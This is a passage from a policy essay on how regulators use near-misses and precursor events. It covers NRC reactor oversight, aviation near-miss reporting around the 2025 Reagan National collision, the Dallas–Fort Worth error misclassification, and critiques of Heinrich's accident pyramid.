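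TVA met the NRC on 2 May. The agenda in TVA's *1B Emergency Diesel Generator Regulatory Conference* (2024) lists one speaker on compliance and the performance deficiency, and another on the risk evaluation. A company can avoid a serious finding by persuading the NRC either that there was no performance deficiency or that the risk was low. After reviewing TVA's evaluation, the NRC agreed that there had been no performance deficiency, so it had no basis for a finding of White or higher, however dangerous the failure had been.

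The precursor analysts scored the failure at 10⁻⁵ for one reactor, which is on the border between White and Yellow on the colour scale, and at 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the other, which is well inside White. Because there was no performance deficiency, the failure did not change either reactor's column. If there had been one, the same scores might have put the first reactor in Column 3 and the second in Column 2.

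An engineer can work out how much risk an event carried from the state of the equipment, but deciding whether the operator was to blame takes evidence about what people knew, what the rules required and what a competent operator would have done. The NRC keeps these two judgements separate by running two programmes. One lists precursors regardless of blame, and the other issues findings that identify companies whose management may need attention.

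Extra inspection is arguably still justified without proof of fault. An operator who is blameless for one broken valve may have been careless about the rest of the engine, and an inspector may need to look to find out. The NRC already accepts this reasoning for performance indicators, which don't require a performance deficiency, so an unplanned shutdown counts even if nobody was to blame. A drafter who wants other events to lead to extra inspection without proof of fault should say so in the rule, because a word such as "violation" or "deficiency" in the definition will exclude cases like Sequoyah.

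### When shutting down counts against the plant

The best-known indicator is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns, or scrams, per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly a year at 80 percent availability. A rate above three is White, above six Yellow and above 25 Red. A reactor with three shutdowns in 6,500 hours has a rate of 3.2 and turns White. One with three in 8,500 hours has a rate of 2.5 and stays Green.

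The count includes shutdowns that operators start by hand, which caused a dispute when the process was new. Industry representatives warned that the measure could discourage cautious decisions. For example, if the water supply to a steam generator is faltering, the operator can shut the reactor down, which adds one to the count, or try to restore the supply, which adds one only if the attempt fails and the reactor shuts down automatically. Someone who cares about the indicator has a reason to delay the shutdown, even though delaying is less safe.

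Leaving manual shutdowns out of the count would have created a different problem, because operators who saw an automatic shutdown coming could keep it off the record by pressing the button a few seconds earlier. This wouldn't harm the reactor, but the NRC would lose sight of the equipment failures behind the shutdown. The agency tested a reworded replacement for the measure but ultimately kept counting both kinds of shutdown.

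The NRC made a larger change to a companion indicator, which had covered shutdowns in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. In 2007 it replaced this with a count of shutdowns "with complications". Reviewers go through a list of questions about what happened after the shutdown, such as whether control rods failed to go in, whether a safety circuit lost power and whether the emergency injection signal came on. The revised indicator is a better precursor measure because it records which safeguards failed after the shutdown, and an operator who shuts down early with all the equipment working adds nothing to the count.

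The basic count still includes the cautious shutdown, so the incentive is smaller but remains. The threshold also reduces it, since a plant with one or two shutdowns a year stays Green. In their 2026 paper, NRC staff describe shutdown data as objective and "generally not subject to interpretation". That is true of the counting, but control room staff still decide whether some of these shutdowns happen.

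According to the same paper, every indicator that left the Green band between 2015 and 2024 involved a disturbance to the running plant. The NRC staff had planned in 2025 to overhaul the whole set of indicators and add new measures, but dropped the idea after industry representatives said that the NRC already had access to the necessary data. The staff now intend to review indicators one at a time. They also proposed to abolish the separate procedure for checking the figures that operators submit and to move its important parts into other inspections.

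### Do small findings add up?

Under the old matrix, three White inputs in one performance area had the same effect as a Yellow. This is hard to justify on risk alone. Three White findings at 2 × 10⁻⁶ each add up to 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is less than a single White finding at 9 × 10⁻⁶, and the single finding would have left the plant in Column 2. The better reason for counting them together is that three separate failings in a short time suggest something is wrong with how the plant is run, and the next failing may be worse.

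In June 2025 NRC staff asked the commissioners to end the practice. They argued that each White finding should prompt its own response, as each Green one does, and pointed out that no plant since 2015 had reached Column 3 by accumulating White inputs. They conceded that a declining plant might stay in Column 2 too long. Two commissioners objected. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045* said the same ten-year record might mean the rule was working as intended. *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* called the change premature because the agency was about to stop counting some White findings, and the threshold of three might then be about right.

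Column 3 may be empty because operators fear being placed in it and so avoid a third White finding, or because they have improved so much that the rule no longer matters.

The staff's paper has more useful evidence from a separate programme. Inspectors label the underlying cause of each finding, such as a weakness in human performance or in how the plant finds and fixes problems. If enough findings at one plant share a cause within a year, the NRC records a theme. An internal review found that plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within the next year, and nearly twice as likely to have a precursor.

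Some of this may be circular, since inspectors who already distrust a plant could produce both the theme and the later finding, and about half of all precursors also come from inspectors' findings. Even so, it is evidence that minor findings with a common cause can together warn of trouble that none would reveal alone, and it weakens the argument for treating each White finding separately.

In 2015 the NRC raised the threshold for a theme from four findings with the same specific cause to six. Plants have crossed the new threshold six times since then. The staff calculated that they would have crossed the old one 89 times, though half of those themes would have lasted for only one assessment period. The right threshold depends on what the regulator does when a plant crosses it.

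The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners disapproved at least part of the staff's package, but each disputed change had a majority. In their decision of 26 January 2026, the commissioners ended the practice of adding up White inputs. They kept the programme on common causes, reduced its 23 labels to three broad ones, and asked the staff to reconsider the threshold for a theme.

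### Credit for finding your own faults

Under the January decision, a White finding also no longer counts in the action matrix if the operator discovered the problem itself, though inspectors still check that the operator has fixed it. The staff wanted to give operators a stronger reason to look for problems before a safety system is actually needed. They estimated that roughly 20 percent of White findings over the previous decade might have qualified.

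This had broad support, including from Crowell and Marzano, although the staff's paper records a reasonable objection. Operators already have a duty to find and record such conditions, so it is debatable whether they need a reward for doing so. A plant that keeps finding its own White problems may be in decline, and the matrix will no longer show that.

Within four months the industry was contesting the definition. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) writes for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, that the line between "licensee-identified" and "self-revealed" problems has become "materially important" now that consequences depend on it. Under the NRC's guidance of May 2026, a problem is licensee-identified if staff find it through deliberate observation or a good questioning attitude. It is self-revealed if it becomes obvious through a failure,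 a valid alarm or equipment that does not work when tested. Riti objects that operators install alarms and run tests to find problems, and asks the NRC to give them credit for problems detected this way. He also wants the NRC to presume that an operator deserves credit whenever it logs a problem before the NRC identifies it, even if an announced inspection prompted the search.

The argument is partly persuasive, because a company that sets an alarm to go off early has done something useful and gets no credit for it under the current definition. But a modern plant has instruments on almost everything, so a broad reading could remove many White findings from the matrix. Equipment that fails a test outright, as Sequoyah's generator did, would still count as self-revealed under the proposal. Anyone who writes a discount for self-reported events into a rule should expect the same argument and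 decide in advance how to treat a fault that a monitoring system detects.

### Grading the regulator

The NRC also uses precursors to judge its own performance. Its performance plans have set a ceiling on significant precursors, which was one a year in the early 2000s and later zero. The agency also considers significant precursors for the annual report to Congress that the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires. The report covers "abnormal occurrences", unscheduled events that the agency determines to be significant for public health or safety. The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* (2026) lists nine for fiscal year 2025. Four were medical events, and the others included a lost industrial radiography source and overexposed radiation workers.

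A ceiling like this is easy to explain to Congress, but Congress learns very little from it. If the true rate of significant precursors doubled from one every ten years to one every five, the chance of a year without any would fall only from about 90 percent to 82 percent, so the agency would usually meet a target of zero in either case. The agency could have met the older ceiling of one even in a year that included the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse. The NRC also produces the scores itself, which gives it an interest in the result, however honest its analysts are.

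The NRC staff relied on more common events, which avoid the problem of small numbers, when they proposed cutting inspections in February 2026. They reported that precursors had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, that the shutdown rate since 2020 was roughly half that of the first five years, and that the average number of findings above Green per year had been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than before. Routine inspection at a typical site had fallen by only 7 percent over the whole period, from 2,165 hours a year to 2,012. The staff concluded that performance had improved faster than oversight had adjusted, and recommended changes that, with others already approved, would reduce direct inspection by 38 percent.

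The long decline seems real, and the staff checked that reactor closures do not explain it. But the precursor count has had no significant trend since 2015, so most of the improvement is more than a decade old. The staff also attribute much of the fall in serious findings to modifications that make any given equipment failure less dangerous. Those modifications improve safety, but they are not evidence that operators have become better at avoiding failures.

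Counts of findings also depend on how hard inspectors look. Green findings reached their low point in 2020, when the pandemic restricted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The staff therefore gave them less weight and relied more on measures they considered less open to judgement. But those measures also depend partly on inspections, because many precursors start as inspection findings. If inspectors spend less time at plants, some of the counts that justified the cut may fall further.

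The commissioners approved the changes on 25 March 2026. Their chairman, Ho Nieh, said that they "right-size our oversight program" (*NRC adopts ROP updates*, Nuclear News, 2026). Allison Macfarlane, a former chair, was more worried about the agency's independence. In Nilsen's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has* (2026), she pointed to Fukushima, where the regulator and operator had colluded for years, including through self-inspections that missed safety problems. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find".

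One of the smaller reductions is to the review of boric acid corrosion, the process that ate through the vessel head at Davis-Besse. The staff based this reduction on survey data and industry performance, which are reasonable guides to problems that recur every few years. But they will hardly reflect a corrosion failure that has come close to disaster once in the history of the fleet.

The commissioners asked for an assessment of the cumulative effects, with a target date of December 2028, and said the staff could adjust inspections again if safety declined significantly. In the meantime, the NRC has proposed a wider overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, as gHale reported in September (*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

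Precursor counts would be slow to reveal a decline in safety. The fleet has averaged about seven precursors a year over the past decade, or 15 in two years. A two-year total would have to reach about 22, roughly 50% more, before chance became an unlikely explanation for the increase. Themes in minor findings might give an earlier warning, but only if inspectors are there to write the findings.

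## How to get near-misses reported and acted on: aviation

Aviation authorities rely less on inspectors than the NRC does. They rely more on pilots and controllers, who report their own mistakes and narrow escapes, and on radar and flight recorders, which pick up events that nobody reports. These sources produce a great deal of data. Between October 2021 and December 2024, radar near Reagan National Airport in Washington recorded 15,214 occasions when an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 29 January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided there, killing all 67 people aboard. These figures come from *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents.

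The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, had access to most of the data before the accident. Aviation is therefore a good place to study how to persuade people to report near-misses and how to make sure that somebody responds.

### What people have to report

The narrowest duty covers *serious incidents*. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that created the UN's aviation agency (ICAO), defines these as incidents whose circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident. One example it gives is a near collision that required an evasive manoeuvre. The country where a serious incident happens must investigate it if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kilograms. Under the annex, the purpose of the investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to assign blame.

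A full investigation takes months, so a country can carry one out only for the worst events. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 covers many more events by requiring pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report anything on a long official list within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. The employer must also analyse the event and, if it finds a safety risk, send the authority its preliminary results within 30 days. In the United States, controllers must file a mandatory occurrence report by the end of their shift if they suspect that aircraft have come closer than the rules allow.

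Compulsory reporting can produce so many reports that the important events are hard to find. Controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airspace around Reagan National from March 2013 to March 2024, and only 90 concerned close calls between helicopters and airplanes. A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee that people will do so. A former employee of the airport's control tower told the NTSB that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility "look bad".

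### Immunity for people who report themselves

A pilot who misreads an altitude and corrects the mistake in time may be the only person who knows about it. If she could lose her licence for reporting it, she has good reason to keep quiet. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect such reports. NASA runs the system, so the reports don't go to the FAA, which disciplines pilots. NASA's analysts screen each report for urgent hazards, remove identifying details, and add it to a public database.

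A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prohibits the FAA from using these reports in enforcement actions unless they concern accidents or crimes. The FAA can still prove a reported violation from other evidence, such as a radar recording. In that case, under an FAA advisory circular, the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event within ten days and has had no other violation in the past five years, and if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence.

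The immunity is therefore limited, and much of the incentive to report comes from the ten-day deadline. A pilot often can't tell within ten days whether the FAA has noticed her mistake, so reporting it is safest.

Many American airlines also run their own reporting programmes. A committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews each report, and nobody may use an accepted report as a basis for discipline. The committee rejects reports that appear to involve gross negligence, substance abuse or deliberate falsification. Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. European legislation protects reporters except in cases of wilful misconduct or a manifest and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

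These protections make the data harder to use. American airlines pool their reports and flight recordings in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing, which more than 250 organisations had joined by 2024. Even after the Washington collision, the NTSB could get only high-level summaries of the pooled reports, because its agreement with the programme's board restricts what it can request and publish. A safe harbour for AI developers would involve the same trade-off between protecting reports and being able to use them.

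The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, a federal agency with no power to regulate, has extended confidential reporting to other industries. Its *Precursor Safety Data Publications* lists the output of the Precursor Safety Data Program, which covers offshore oil and gas, shipping and public transit. The program's legal basis is stronger than NASA's because a federal statistics law makes it a crime for bureau staff to disclose identifiable reports and allows the bureau to use them only for statistics.

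So a regulator can learn from the bureau that a type of valve is failing across an industry, but not which company had the failure last week. In December 2025, for instance, the bureau published a special report on one kind of safety valve for offshore wells. Confidentiality this strict suits a programme meant to find common equipment faults, but not one meant to help a regulator decide which operator to inspect. The bureau's work can also be slow, since the latest annual offshore reports on the list cover 2023.

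### What recorders and radar pick up

Automatically recorded data doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and gives two levels of warning. A *traffic advisory* alerts the pilots that another aircraft is close. A *resolution advisory* instructs them to climb or descend. Airlines can retrieve both kinds of warning from flight recorders, and ground receivers can also pick up resolution advisories.

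From 2021 to 2024, recorders on airliners near Reagan National captured 5,328 traffic advisories caused by helicopters, about 111 a month, and 78 resolution advisories. The real number of traffic advisories was higher, because about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record them.

Radar can measure the distance between any two aircraft it tracks, even if neither has a warning system, but it can't show what the pilots intended. Controllers often let a pilot who can see another aircraft take responsibility for staying clear of it, a practice called visual separation. On radar, a helicopter whose pilot is deliberately passing behind a jet looks the same as one whose pilot hasn't seen the jet.

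Even a few reports can be useful, because people can explain what they saw and why it surprised them. NASA's database contained 33 reports of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near Reagan National from 1988 to 2024, less than one a year and too few to analyze for trends. But when the NTSB read the 13 most recent, it found pilots and controllers describing four problems that also featured in the collision: poor radio communication, helicopters above their permitted altitude, one controller doing two jobs, and conflicts on the approach to runway 33.

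A regulator would have needed counts to know how often the aircraft came close, and accounts to learn why.

### Grading a near-miss

The FAA grades *runway incursions*, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be, mainly by how close they came to a collision.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The parties narrowly avoided a collision |
| B | Separation shrank and a collision was a significant possibility |
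| C | There was ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| D | Someone was wrongly on the runway, with no immediate safety consequence |

The FAA's treatment of near-misses in the air used to depend on who was at fault. The FAA is part of the Department of Transportation (DOT), whose inspector general audits it. DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) describes an event on 6 July 2007, when a pilot under the control of the Atlanta approach facility flew in the wrong direction. Two regional jets came within about 3,300 feet of each other at the same altitude. The rules required them to be three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, so they had less than a fifth of the required horizontal distance.

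Because a pilot caused this incident, the FAA did not grade its severity or look for similar cases. If a controller had caused it, the FAA would have classed it as serious on a scale from A to C. The auditors applied the scale for controller errors to 478 losses of separation that pilots had caused in one year, and estimated that a third would have been in the two most serious categories.

They recommended grading both kinds of event. The FAA refused, saying it already considered how serious a violation was when it set the punishment. That reply addressed only penalties, but a regulator also needs severity grades to find dangerous patterns. Two jets at the same altitude and 3,300 feet apart are in equal danger whoever made the mistake.

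European authorities use a different method, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which has been compulsory since 2023. The assessor gives each event a letter for how bad the accident could plausibly have been and a digit for the barriers that still stood between the event and that accident. The scheme lists eight types of barrier, including procedures, human awareness, warning systems and last-moment recovery, and gives each a fixed weight. The assessor adds up the weights of the barriers that worked or were still available and converts the total into a digit from 0 to 9, where 0 means that no barriers remained.

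For the Atlanta event, the scheme would start from a collision between two passenger jets, which would probably kill everyone aboard, so the letter would be near the top of the scale however far apart the jets had passed. The digit would depend on what kept them apart. If the collision-avoidance systems sounded and both crews obeyed, the procedures had failed but the warning systems had worked, and the crews might still have seen each other without them. If there was no warning and nobody noticed, the jets missed by luck, so the digit would be lower and the event more serious. A scale based on distance would grade both cases the same, because the jets were 3,300 feet apart in each.

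The method resembles the NRC's scoring of reactor events but uses fixed weights instead of calculated probabilities. It measures danger better than distance does, but it is harder to check and requires more judgement, and two assessors may disagree about whether a barrier was still available. An FAA safety manager acknowledged this difficulty at the NTSB's hearing on the Washington collision, saying that reviewers might differ in "their perception of what is the possibility of collision". A drafter could use distance to decide which events a firm must report, and assess the barriers to decide how serious each one was.

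### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports equals the number of near-misses multiplied by the reporting rate, the share that people report. A regulator usually sees only the reports. Suppose an airline has 1,000 near-misses in the first year and its staff report 20 percent of them. The table shows three possible second years.

| | Near-misses | Reporting rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
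| First year | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Same risk, more trust | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |
| Lower risk, more trust | 750 | 40% | 300 |
| Higher risk, more fear | 1,500 | 10% | 150 |

If the reporting rate rises from 20 to 40 percent, reports double even if the risk hasn't changed. An airline whose near-misses fall by a quarter will appear 50 percent worse if its reporting rate also doubles because staff have come to trust the system. The most dangerous airline in the table has the fewest reports. A regulator who fined airlines for a rising count would punish the two that had improved their reporting and give every airline a reason to discourage it. An analyst also needs to know the reporting rate to test whether an airline's true incident rate predicts fatal accidents.

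One way to estimate that rate is to match reports from separate groups. Suppose pilots report 40 near-misses in a month, controllers report 30, and 12 events appear on both lists. Pilots reported 12 of the 30 events that controllers knew about, which suggests that pilots report about 40 percent of near-misses. If so, their 40 reports represent roughly 100 near-misses. This assumes that the two groups report independently. An alarming event is more likely to appear on both lists, so the estimate will tend to be too low, but it is much better than assuming that only the 58 known events occurred. The FAA already links pilots' and controllers' reports of the same event, so the data for this kind of estimate exist.

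Automatic detection can also help show whether a rise in reports reflects more incidents or better reporting. In 2009 the FAA's high-altitude control centres had software that reported losses of separation, while facilities that handled arrivals and departures relied on controllers to report their own. If self-reports had doubled while the automatic count stayed flat, better reporting would have been the likelier explanation, though a real increase confined to arrivals and departures would have produced the same pattern.

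Pilots at Washington filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters in less than five years, while radar data showed 15,214 encounters in just over three. This difference does not establish that pilots failed to report most close calls. The NTSB notes that the radar counts ignore visual separation, so many of the encounters may have been routine events that pilots were not meant to report. Calculating a reporting rate requires a definition of a reportable event that can be applied to both sets of data.

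### Controller errors recorded as pilot errors at Dallas–Fort Worth

Reporting can also fail after a controller has told a supervisor about an event. The Department of Transportation's inspector general twice investigated the facility that directs arrivals and departures around Dallas–Fort Worth. *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) followed allegations that managers were concealing controllers' mistakes. FAA policy required supervisors to replay the radar and voice recordings, but since 1996 supervisors there had only asked controllers whether they had made an error. The FAA promised two years of unannounced checks.

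The managers then began replaying the recordings but misreporting what they showed. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008), they misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as "non-events," meaning that no loss of separation had occurred. Fifty-two of the 62 were operational errors, in which a controller had let aircraft come too close together, and 15 of those were in the two most serious categories.

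One simple method involved the facility's three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers would pick a sensor that showed enough separation and ignore the one that had supplied the controller's screen. In other cases they closed an investigation on the grounds that the pilot and controller had coordinated properly, although the recordings showed that they had done so only after the aircraft were too close.

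To test whether these were honest mistakes, the investigators compared Dallas–Fort Worth with other facilities. From March to July 2007, 8 of the 32 pilot deviations recorded at Dallas–Fort Worth (25 percent) were really controller errors, while the share at similar facilities nationwide was about 3 percent. Eight is a small number, but the share at Dallas–Fort Worth over a longer period was 29 percent (37 of 129). FAA investigators from the regional office had also told the managers that some of the classifications were obviously wrong, and the managers had ignored them.

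The DOT Office of Inspector General found compelling evidence that the misclassification was intentional but could not establish a motive. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblowers' disclosures, told the President that officials had done it to record fewer controller errors. Managers had an incentive to do so, because the FAA had targets for reducing serious controller errors but none for losses of separation caused by pilots. A manager could remove an event from the count covered by the targets by attributing it to the pilot, and the event would also lose its severity grade.

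The quality assurance manager, whose job was to check these decisions, reported to the facility's managers, who also wrote his performance evaluations. The inspector general recommended taking quality assurance out of the facilities' control, sending auditors without notice, and speeding up installation of software that detects losses of separation automatically. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA had reassigned the facility's manager and assistant manager and conceded that it had not properly carried out its earlier commitment. The FAA also introduced a procedure for controllers to report their own mistakes without penalty, according to The Washington Times (2008).

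Other facilities seem to have been much more honest. In the 2009 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General examined 372 events elsewhere and found only three that should have been classified as controller errors. But the auditors could sample only recorded events, and the facilities handling arrivals and departures still had no automatic reporting system. The audit is therefore good evidence that managers elsewhere classified recorded events correctly, but much weaker evidence that controllers reported all of them. According to the audit, FAA headquarters had missed the problem at Dallas–Fort Worth for so long because the office responsible for investigations and evaluations had shrunk from 79 employees to 24 over ten years.

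### The warnings at Reagan National

By 2025 the FAA had the automatic data that the inspector general had wanted. Helicopters near Reagan National flew along the Potomac on Route 4, a charted path that crossed beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet over the river's east bank would have been about 75 feet below an airliner descending normally, and closer if it strayed towards the middle of the river. On the night of the accident, the helicopter was at about 278 feet when it hit the jet.

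Several separate systems held evidence of close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport.

| Source | Period | Events | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Feb 2020 – Oct 2024 | 85 | Airlines, pooled programme |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Jan 2011 – Aug 2023 | 26 | FAA, pooled programme |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | Mar 2013 – Mar 2024 | 90 | FAA, pooled programme |
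| NASA's reporting system | 1988 – 2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | Oct 2019 – Feb 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Resolution advisories on airliners' recorders | 2021 – 2024 | 78 | Airlines, pooled programme |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 15,214 | FAA, pooled programme |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | Oct 2021 – Dec 2024 | 85 | FAA, pooled programme |

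Some of the reports may describe the same events, so the rows can't be added to get a total. The number 85 appears twice by coincidence. The 85 closest radar encounters were about 0.009 percent of the 944,179 commercial operations in the period, and all involved an arriving airplane.

One common safety measure, the rate of resolution advisories, missed the final part of the approach to runway 33, where planes came closest to Route 4. These advisories are the collision-avoidance system's instructions to climb or descend, and the system suppresses them below 900 feet, partly to avoid distracting pilots with false alarms near the ground. Pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257, so it looked safer than average. The jet's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but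 no instruction to climb.

### Who knew what

The Army, which knew the least, did not take part in the pooled programme, request FAA data or collect safety data from its helicopters' recorders. Military policy required it to monitor its flight data, but an Army official told the NTSB that the requirement had never received funding. A later radar analysis found that 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the part of Route 4 where the collision happened had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. The Army's own reporting system contained no reports of near-misses near the airport, and the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. The NTSB found no sign that the pilots feared punishment for raising concerns, so immunity would probably not have helped much.

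PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, saw its own pilots' reports and the pooled data, which arrived three to six months late. It had no access to the radar data on how close aircraft had come to each other. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had caused a warning in an airliner's cockpit. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures.

The NTSB found that the FAA had no standard definition of "too close", so nobody could say whether 390 encounters a month was a lot, or whether Washington was worse than another city. The FAA's software scored each encounter by distance, projected distance and closing speed, and sent the riskiest to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it sent them 874 from the Washington area. The reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in the same period.

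The NTSB attributes this to reviewers making subjective judgements and looking mainly for breaches of the rules. Visual separation was allowed, so a helicopter could pass very close to a jet without anyone breaking a rule. The NRC lists precursors even when nobody is at fault, as with the generator at Sequoyah, but the FAA's reviewers in effect discarded such events.

After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area in 2013, controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that section of Route 4. FAA managers did not adopt the proposal, and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. When the group asked instead for warnings about "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, the FAA replied that the term applied to movements on the ground. The agency's rules required annual reviews of helicopter routes, but investigators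 found no evidence that it had done them for Washington. In 2022 it also started a process for analysing which safety barriers were failing at particular facilities, but stopped it for revision after three months.

Hindsight somewhat weakens the lessons that can be drawn from the radar counts. Investigators searched the data after they knew where the collision had happened, and any busy airport might yield alarming numbers if someone looked as hard. More than 15,000 encounters without a collision could even have seemed reassuring. The objection has very little force against the working group's proposal, which identified the right stretch of the route more than a decade before the accident.

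Something like the NRC's action matrix would have helped, because it would have required a response even from managers who were busy or unconvinced. The FAA had no equivalent for a dangerous piece of airspace. A simple rule might have required the FAA to review any helicopter route with more than a certain number of encounters within 500 feet each year, and to publish the review by a deadline, with its reasons if it left the route unchanged. Radar data from 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters that close on the two routes past the airport. The FAA would first have needed to test the threshold on other airports to see how many reviews it would produce.

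### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the collision. On 14 March 2025, three days after the NTSB issued urgent recommendations, it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts. The FAA had resisted this change for more than a decade but made it within seven weeks of the accident. It later removed the whole route. In January 2026 it published an interim final rule restricting traffic around the airport, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

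The FAA also began using its radar data to look for similar conflicts elsewhere. It published an analysis of other airports with helicopter routes in April 2025 and finished a nationwide audit of helicopter charts in November, with corrections due by 29 October 2026. In December 2025 the FAA's administrator announced a single safety management system for the whole agency, partly so that it acts quickly on lessons from near-misses. The Army changed its reporting system so that every report goes to the unit's safety officer, who must respond to it.

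The reforms that would matter most for a precursor rule were still only recommendations when the NTSB published its report in January 2026. The NTSB asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter, publish a database of such encounters and their locations, and promptly notify everyone involved in one. It asked the Army to start monitoring its helicopters' flight data and to find out why its pilots don't file reports. These recommendations are not binding, and the FAA had rejected earlier NTSB recommendations on collision-warning equipment as recently as November 2024, less than three months before the accident.

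## How to test whether minor events predict disasters

The belief that minor events predict disasters is much older than the NRC's precursor programme. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich of the Travelers Insurance Company estimated that out of every 330 accidents at work, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Safety managers have drawn the ratio as a pyramid ever since, and many have concluded that reducing the accidents at the base will reduce the major injuries at the peak in proportion.

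### What Heinrich counted

Heinrich defined a major injury as any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and a minor one as a scratch, bruise or cut that needs first aid. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, concludes that almost anything beyond first aid would have counted as major. He mentions a safety director who thought his company had confirmed Heinrich's ratio of major to minor injuries because it had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work in a year, although Heinrich would have counted all 31 as major.

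Nobody can check Heinrich's figures. Manuele could not find the underlying research, and the co-author of a later edition told him that he had worked only from Heinrich's earlier books. In the first edition, Heinrich wrote that all 330 accidents had the same cause. In the second he instead called them accidents of the same kind, and in the third he added that they involved the same person. He explained neither change. In the fourth edition, 28 years after the first, he gave the source as a study of more than 5,000 cases. By his ratio, over 4,500 of those would have hurt nobody, and companies rarely kept files on such accidents.

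In *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, Heinrich himself complained that the "cause" codes in insurers' records named the machine instead of the cause. If a worker removed the guard from a lathe against instructions and the gears injured him, the insurer would file the case under gears.

Even an exact ratio of minor to major accidents would not show that preventing minor ones prevents major ones. Suppose a factory has 330 accidents a year: 300 slips, which never cause a major injury, and 30 leaks from pressurised pipes, one of which causes a major injury. New flooring halves the slips. Total accidents fall by 45 percent, but workers are as likely as before to suffer a major injury, because the flooring does not prevent leaks.

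Insurance claims suggest that something like this happens in practice. Manuele cites American figures for 1999 and 2003, adjusted for inflation. The frequency of claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as that of claims between $10,000 and $50,000, and about five times as much as that of claims above $50,000. Cost is a rough guide to severity, since medical prices can rise faster than general inflation and push the same injury into a higher band. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that severe injuries fall in proportion to minor ones. They don't rule out a weaker connection, and Manuele accepts that frequent accidents may warn of a severe one if they involve a high-energy source, such as electrical equipment or powered vehicles.

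### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger of such an accident.

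The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, came to the same conclusion after reviewing BP's five American refineries. It distinguished personal safety, which concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. It found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety. An employer can reduce injuries with handrails and safer driving without fixing a faulty gauge on a tower full of fuel.

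BP had better warnings. In the years before the explosion, there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and the liquid level in the tower had been high during most startups of the unit. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace regulator, had concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates and so gave less attention to rare catastrophes.

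Five years later, BP and the drilling contractor Transocean were relying on injury rates offshore. On 20 April 2010, company executives flew to the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time incidents. The well blew out that day, and 11 people died. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) describes two earlier events that resembled the disaster much more closely than any fall or dropped object:

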